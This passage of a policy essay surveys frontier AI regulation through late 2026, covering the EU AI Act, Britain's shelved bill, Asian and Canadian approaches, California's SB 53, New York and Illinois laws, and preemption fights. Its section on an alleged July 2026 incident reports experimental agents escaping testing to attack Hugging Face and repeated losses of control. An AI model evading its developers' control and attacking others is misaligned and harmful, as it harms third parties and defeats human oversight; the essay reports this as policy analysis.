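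The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the Act's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counted more than 30 models above the threshold in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more models that are well behind the frontier, so the Commission may have to raise it.

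Developers of these models have to do four things:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers

The Commission can demand information, examine a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers to reduce dangers as well as report them, whereas Biden's order required only reporting. However, the Act does not define how much risk is too much.

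A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and others. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. A developer that follows this chapter writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model against that level and sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale in Europe. The developer must always consider the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

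Much of this repeats what the companies promised in Seoul, but a regulator now reads the results. Each company still proposes its own limits on acceptable risk.

Companies must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines in return for signing. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed, and Meta refused.

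Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. So at least one American company that strongly disliked European regulation accepted the part about catastrophic risk. None of the large Chinese developers is on the European Commission's list of signatories. They must still comply with the AI Act if they sell models in Europe, but the AI Office will have to find out how each one does so.

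The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Verdict reports that for models already on the market by that date, enforcement starts in August 2027. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL told its members that the AI Office's full powers to investigate, enforce and impose penalties had applied since 2 August 2026. By then the US government had spent eighteen months attacking European technology law.

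### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The European retreat that drew the most attention concerned a different part of the Act. The Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). The law firm Garrigues reports that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules they postponed were due to apply.

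It mainly delays duties for "high-risk" systems, AI products used where mistakes can seriously hurt people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates. Rules for AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws move to 2 August 2028. Companies whose image, audio and text generators were already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to label the output.

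The frontier duties stayed on schedule. Pearce, of the law firm K&L Gates, lists the provisions on general-purpose AI among those the Omnibus did not defer. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more powers. Where one company makes both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office, rather than national authorities, now supervises the product too. Orrick, another law firm, adds that the amendments clarify the Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. The amendments also ban AI made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

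The Omnibus still weakened the protection that Europeans could expect in 2026. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* notes that the consumer organisation BEUC criticised it for weakening important safeguards, while industry groups thought it had missed a chance to simplify the law further. The EU chose to postpone the high-risk rules on hiring, credit and policing and keep those on loss of control. Critics in 2023 had feared that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms like these. The EU's choice does not prove them right, since the high-risk rules had practical problems of their own.

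### Britain's missing bill

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won the election, the new government said in the King's Speech that July that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but its list of planned bills did not include one on AI. In November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would come in 2025 that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute that became AISI more independence from ministers.

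The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had expected to publish the bill around the previous Christmas but had delayed it, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. By June they had put it off for at least another year and were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which creative industries and AI companies were fighting over. Ritchie and colleagues noted that summer that the government had not yet kept its promise, and proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced models.

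Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, gave the issue new prominence in the autumn of 2026. At Labour's conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to develop a global code. A government spokesperson, quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), warned against assuming that existing rules would always be enough. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said ministers were still considering "the full range of potential interventions".

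Narayan then gave an odd reason for not legislating. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told the conference audience Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. Copyright law also does not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States and selling it in Britain.

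Within days the government proposed more substantial measures. In his statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the state could not rely solely on developers to assess their own systems, much as Sunak had argued in 2023. He announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He also said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could protect essential services from loss of control as well as from hackers. In the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

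The British government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems, make it run its own tests and penalise it for refusing. Smith opposes the clause and thinks Parliament had too little time to examine it. The powers could be wide, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow. They would apparently not cover a model that no essential service used, however dangerous it was.

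A cross-party Commons committee wanted much more regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, states that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists ten gaps. Developers do not have to give AISI access, report incidents or prove a model safe, and ministers cannot stop them from releasing it. The committee also wanted controls on models that companies use internally before releasing them. It recommended action on every gap, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

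On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law in a BBC interview. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and that he said independent testing before release should not be a legal duty. Officials also worried that AISI might lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Only days earlier, the head of MI6 had called for testing before release to become normal.

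Reynolds has a point, since Britain has no frontier developer of its own and is a smaller market than the EU. But the available figures suggest that a law might have only a modest effect on model releases. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith cites this as evidence that regulation keeps models away, but Britain had no frontier law, so something else must explain its 7%, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher despite all its additional rules. However, a company might accept rules for access to the European market that it would not accept from Britain.

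Avoiding a law did not secure access either. The White House still interrupted AISI's testing that September. Ministers negotiated to restore it, and Narayan told Parliament in October that AISI was testing the latest models again. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would at least have given ministers something to bargain with, though it might also have provoked a longer interruption.

### South Korea, Japan, Canada and India

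South Korea went ahead with binding rules. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act promotes the industry as well as regulating it. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order and ten times the European one.

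The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would hardly notice that amount, so compliance depends more on a company's reputation and its wish to do business in Korea. Still, South Korea turned a principle from the Seoul summit into law while the United States was moving the other way. Its AI safety institute was also reluctant to follow the Americans and British in changing its vocabulary. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* quotes the Korean institute's director as saying that "safety risks don’t suddenly disappear", and reports that members of the international network of institutes at first rejected an American and British proposal to rename the network.

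Japan chose to promote AI, and its ministers want the country to be the easiest in the world in which to develop and use it. In February 2024, some lawmakers in the governing party drafted a law that would have put duties on developers of the most advanced models, with penalties. The AI Promotion Act that parliament passed in May 2025 has neither. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, asks companies to cooperate and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights. In a draft of December 2024, before Trump returned to office, a government expert group had already recommended relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Japan also kept the AI safety institute it had founded in 2024.

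Canada's proposed AI law lapsed two weeks before Trump's inauguration. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and in 2023 ministers proposed extending it to general-purpose models. The bill had long been in trouble in committee, with critics attacking its vagueness and the lack of consultation. It lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The next government did change its emphasis. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would concentrate on the economic benefits of AI and less on warnings and regulation. Canada kept the safety institute it had launched in November 2024.

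India never had a frontier AI law, but in March 2024 its technology ministry told companies to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups complained. That reversal came eight months before the American election. In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute, organised as a network of universities and other research bodies. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and list "innovation over restraint" as a principle. This approach fits the development agenda India later brought to the New Delhi summit.

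### China's filing rules and warnings about control

China has regulated AI models since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must assess the service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this is a form of approval, because officials can test the model themselves and refuse the filing. By March 2025 they had accepted 346 services.

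A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from passing the test with a model that refuses nearly everything.

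Most of the 31 risks have little to do with catastrophe. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and includes discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. Under the filing rules, Chinese officials can keep a model from the public until it passes a test, a power British ministers lack, but they use it largely to control information. The Interim Measures also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a model could become dangerous inside a laboratory before anyone had to file it.

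Chinese policy documents discuss loss of control more directly. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources for itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The framework also covered the risk of AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version, published in September 2025, added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and described more ways to reduce the risks. Both versions are non-binding guidance for the people who write standards and for companies that want to anticipate future rules.

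Chinese leaders continued to discuss these dangers after Washington had stopped. The State Council, China's cabinet, included AI safety incidents in its revised national emergency plan in February 2025. At a Communist Party Politburo meeting that April, Xi Jinping spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Seventeen Chinese companies had also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024.

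Yet China also retreated from a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but its 2025 plan did not. In August 2025, the government launched a campaign to spread AI through the economy. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring of AI risks. China strictly controls AI services offered to the public and often warns of catastrophic risks, but it imposes few binding duties designed to prevent them.

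### Imitation, pressure or domestic causes?

| | What leaders stressed by late 2026 | Institutions | Binding duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Growth and simpler rules; systemic risk still in official policy | AI Office, with wider powers since July 2026 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Britain | AI risk again, alongside growth | AISI, without legal powers | None; limited powers proposed in the cyber bill |
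| South Korea | Growth and trust | AI safety institute | Since January 2026; small fines, with a grace period |
| Japan | Making AI easy to develop and use | AI safety institute | None |
| Canada | Economic benefits | AI safety institute | None; the proposed law lapsed in January 2025 |
| India | Development and access | AI safety institute, organised as a network | None specific to frontier models |
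| China | Growth, with warnings about loss of control | Internet regulator and standards bodies | Tests and filing before public release, mainly about content |

A government that turned from safety to growth might have been imitating the United States, giving in to American threats or responding to worries at home. These causes can operate together, but the evidence for each would differ. If a government was imitating the United States, its turn should have come after the American one. If it was giving in to threats, its first concessions should have been on the rules that Americans dislike most. If it was responding to worries at home, signs of those worries should have appeared before January 2025.

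Resistance to AI regulation in Europe predated Trump's election in November 2024. In November 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind chatbots and wanted developers to write their own codes of conduct. They hoped to protect young companies such as Mistral. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a report on competitiveness requested by the European Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology. He called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year and named the AI Act among the rules that burdened innovators.

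In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years, including the frontier duties, and it refused. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one. The delay also had a practical cause. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they met the high-risk rules, and the law firm Orrick reports that problems with these standards helped drive the extension. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes the Omnibus as an attempt to reduce burdens and deal with acknowledged problems of implementation.

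Bertuzzi reports that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. This pressure does not appear to have decided what went into the Omnibus. The Commission kept the frontier duties, even though most of the companies they bind are American, and postponed rules that also burdened European banks, employers and manufacturers. Pressure may still affect how strictly the AI Office uses its powers, which cannot be judged from the dates of the laws.

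The order of events in Britain is stronger evidence of American influence. The government promised a law before Trump's election, delayed it after he took office and eventually cited access to American models as a reason not to pass it. Rachovitsa also argues that Britain changed course in 2025 to align with American priorities. She concentrates on the renaming of AISI and the refusal to sign the Paris statement, which are weaker evidence than the bill because the institute continued its work on loss of control. But the copyright dispute also delayed the bill, and British ministers had preferred light regulation for years before Trump returned.

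Even Britain was not quite imitating the United States. Its ministers still warn about loss of control. Reynolds told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear, but he did not deny that they exist, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Britain gave up its bill, at least for now, largely because it depends on companies in another country, and that dependence would constrain a British government even if the next American president were enthusiastic about AI safety.

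## Which American frontier safety measures survived?

While Congress and the White House argued over whether to regulate frontier AI, California passed a frontier safety law in September 2025, New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but none lets an official block a model's release. California's legislature had tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which contained most of what legislators later gave up.

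### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

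The bill's liability provisions caused the most argument. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. Opponents feared that a company that published its model's weights would be liable for what others did with them. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, which courts already expect of anyone whose actions might injure others. They were right that this was not strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Wiener had also softened the bill that August by dropping a dedicated state agency and the threat of prosecution for perjury.

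OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Eight Californian members of Congress, all Democrats, intervened against it, which was unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

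Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

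These reasons do not explain what Newsom did next. If small models are dangerous too, a law should cover more developers, but the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on fewer companies. Its requirements depend no more on where people use a model than SB 1047's did. The two measures differ mainly in what they require of developers, which suggests that those requirements were a bigger obstacle than the threshold.

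### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to propose workable rules. Their report heavily emphasized transparency. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, around its findings (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma over evidence. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad, but late rules may leave people unprotected. Under SB 53, companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state collects evidence for later laws.

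Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order (DLA Piper, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Department of Technology recommends updates to these definitions as the technology changes.

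Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), companies can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must justify the cuts and keep the full version for five years.

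Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The required contents resemble what companies promised at Seoul, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and protection for unreleased weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

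Some information goes only to the state. Large developers regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, because outsiders would otherwise know little about those risks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

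SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed which employees are covered. The protection now applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a crime or other violation, so "illusion" is too strong. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and the general law does little to protect employees who report it.

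The penalty for breaking SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it, under section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code. For the smallest company the law classes as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a frontier developer up to 3% of its annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul sought to scale the bill back after technology companies lobbied her, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed it on 19 December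 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, from March 2026, copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds and its rules on safety frameworks. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes several differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large, privately held developers must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of the company. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication without waiting for the legislature. This power may prove the most important difference, since AI changes faster than legislatures usually pass laws.

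Illinois went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (MeriTalk SLG). From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law, a requirement that California had dropped. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier safety, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

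| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; main duties from 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No; in the 2025 bill | No |
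| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes what California dropped to industry lobbying. That explanation also fits New York, where the ban on risky releases disappeared after a similar campaign. But lobbying did not determine everything, because the companies also faced legislators who wanted some kind of law. Many developers could accept disclosure as a compromise because they already published similar documents.

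### The fight over preemption

Republicans in Washington tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that a state could lose funds if it regulated AI. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

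Many senators who voted against the moratorium wanted to protect state laws on children's safety, fraud and the use of artists' voices, so the vote was hardly an endorsement of frontier regulation. But if the moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, the frontier AI bill its legislature approved about ten weeks after the vote.

In November 2025, with Trump's encouragement, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats, several Republican governors and child-safety groups objected, and the leaders gave up in early December.

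Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

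An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can do so by statute, and a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Because Congress had passed no law on frontier models, the Justice Department had no obvious conflict with a federal statute to cite and would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments. One such argument is that a state may not unduly burden business in other states. The Supreme Court made such a burden harder to prove in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs for the Californian market.

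A free speech challenge may be more dangerous to the states. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, and AI developers could object to compulsory safety reports on similar grounds. The comparison is imperfect because safety reports deal more with technical facts than with contested opinions. Litigation had not stopped SB 53 by November 2026, when Singer and colleagues were advising California on implementing it.

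In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. That June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have stopped them for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal safety rules in return. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

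Senate negotiators were willing to offer more in their September draft, which would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The duty of care and the blocking power resemble the parts of SB 1047 that California had abandoned. By early December 2026, neither draft had become law.

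The state laws lasted partly because their opponents could not agree on a replacement. They also became harder to attack as more states joined. The three states wrote very similar rules, which weakened the usual argument for preemption, that companies cannot cope with fifty different sets of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), too large a share for a developer to give up. The laws also had some support on the right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point.

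### What happened to the companies' own frameworks

The state laws required companies to publish safety frameworks, which companies had first promised to do voluntarily. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before companies at the Seoul summit promised to do the same. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs by the February 2025 deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then, missed its own date for finishing it and published a final version in August. By the end of 2025, METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, counted twelve companies with such frameworks.

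Companies were not bound by the safety frameworks they published. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, and removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracked. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only weeks later. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the strictest policy, dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its leaders argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good if less careful competitors continued.

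OpenAI and Anthropic both worried about what competitors would do, a problem that a common legal rule could solve. SB 53 solves only part of it. A large developer must now have a framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow it. But each company still chooses its own limits, and it may loosen them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also doesn't require companies to keep the most demanding promise made at Seoul, which was to stop developing a model if its risks can't be reduced enough.

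SB 53 may even encourage companies to be cautious about what they promise, because a company that makes more commitments can break more of them. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its older, more ambitious policy as a voluntary one. It weakened that policy in February, almost two months after SB 53 took effect.

The law has at least given outsiders something definite to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 with its latest releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including ones on loss of control, and had not done so. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for such a lapse beyond embarrassment.

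### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents reached the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI later admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

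State officials nevertheless said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A large hack that injures nobody can therefore fall outside both definitions. New York's definitions are almost the same, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to gather early evidence, because failures that hurt nobody can reveal a danger before it causes harm.

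Wiener told Pho that the state should have kept to his original bill, SB 1047. It would have given officials more tools, including outside audits and a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, though the agents might have escaped anyway. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

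When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, the complaint's opening page cited California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. So California's strongest action against a frontier developer rests, at least mainly, on laws that apply to any company. These laws can reach conduct that SB 53 doesn't cover, but only after something has gone wrong.

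### Disclosure without permission

The surviving measures all let developers decide whether to release a model. Companies must describe their precautions, report some accidents and, in Illinois from 2028, pay for compliance audits. Federal testing also continued after 2024, because it was voluntary. Such measures cost companies little and do not delay products, so opponents could hardly claim that they would make America lose the race with China. Officials also did not have to decide how safe a model must be, which nobody had settled.

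Every legislative proposal to give someone other than the developer a say in a model's release failed, from Blumenthal and Hawley's licence to New York's ban on unreasonably risky models. Strict liability made less progress still, as even SB 1047 left it out. Federal officials delayed some models in 2026 through orders and requests, but no licensing law defined when they could do so.

On 12 November 2026 a coalition of consumer and online safety groups, no longer waiting for legislators, sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The halt they seek goes further than anything an American legislature has approved. Singer and colleagues prefer to build on SB 53. They want California to develop better ways to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents and prepare for AI that can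 fully automate AI research. Even if California did all this, it would need a new law before it could keep a model off the market because of a bad evaluation result.

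## Did public concern about AI risk fall after 2023?

American polls give little support to the idea that political leaders moved away from frontier AI safety because voters had stopped worrying about AI. The share of American adults concerned about AI in general jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, then stayed at about half while Congress and the White House turned to growth. The share who feared that AI might end the human race was nine or ten percentage points lower between December 2024 and March 2025 than in the spring of 2023, but it had mostly recovered by the summer of 2025.

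To learn whether people are more worried about AI than before, a pollster has to ask the same question again in the same words, and only a few have done so.

### Concern about AI in daily life

The Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, has asked people six times since 2021, in nearly the same words, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew recruits its respondents to a panel by drawing home addresses at random, so almost any adult could be selected.

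| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew used a longer description of AI, as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. The wording has been the same since December 2022. Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months after that, and has hardly changed since. Those months included the first wave of ChatGPT's popularity, both open letters and the first Senate hearing.

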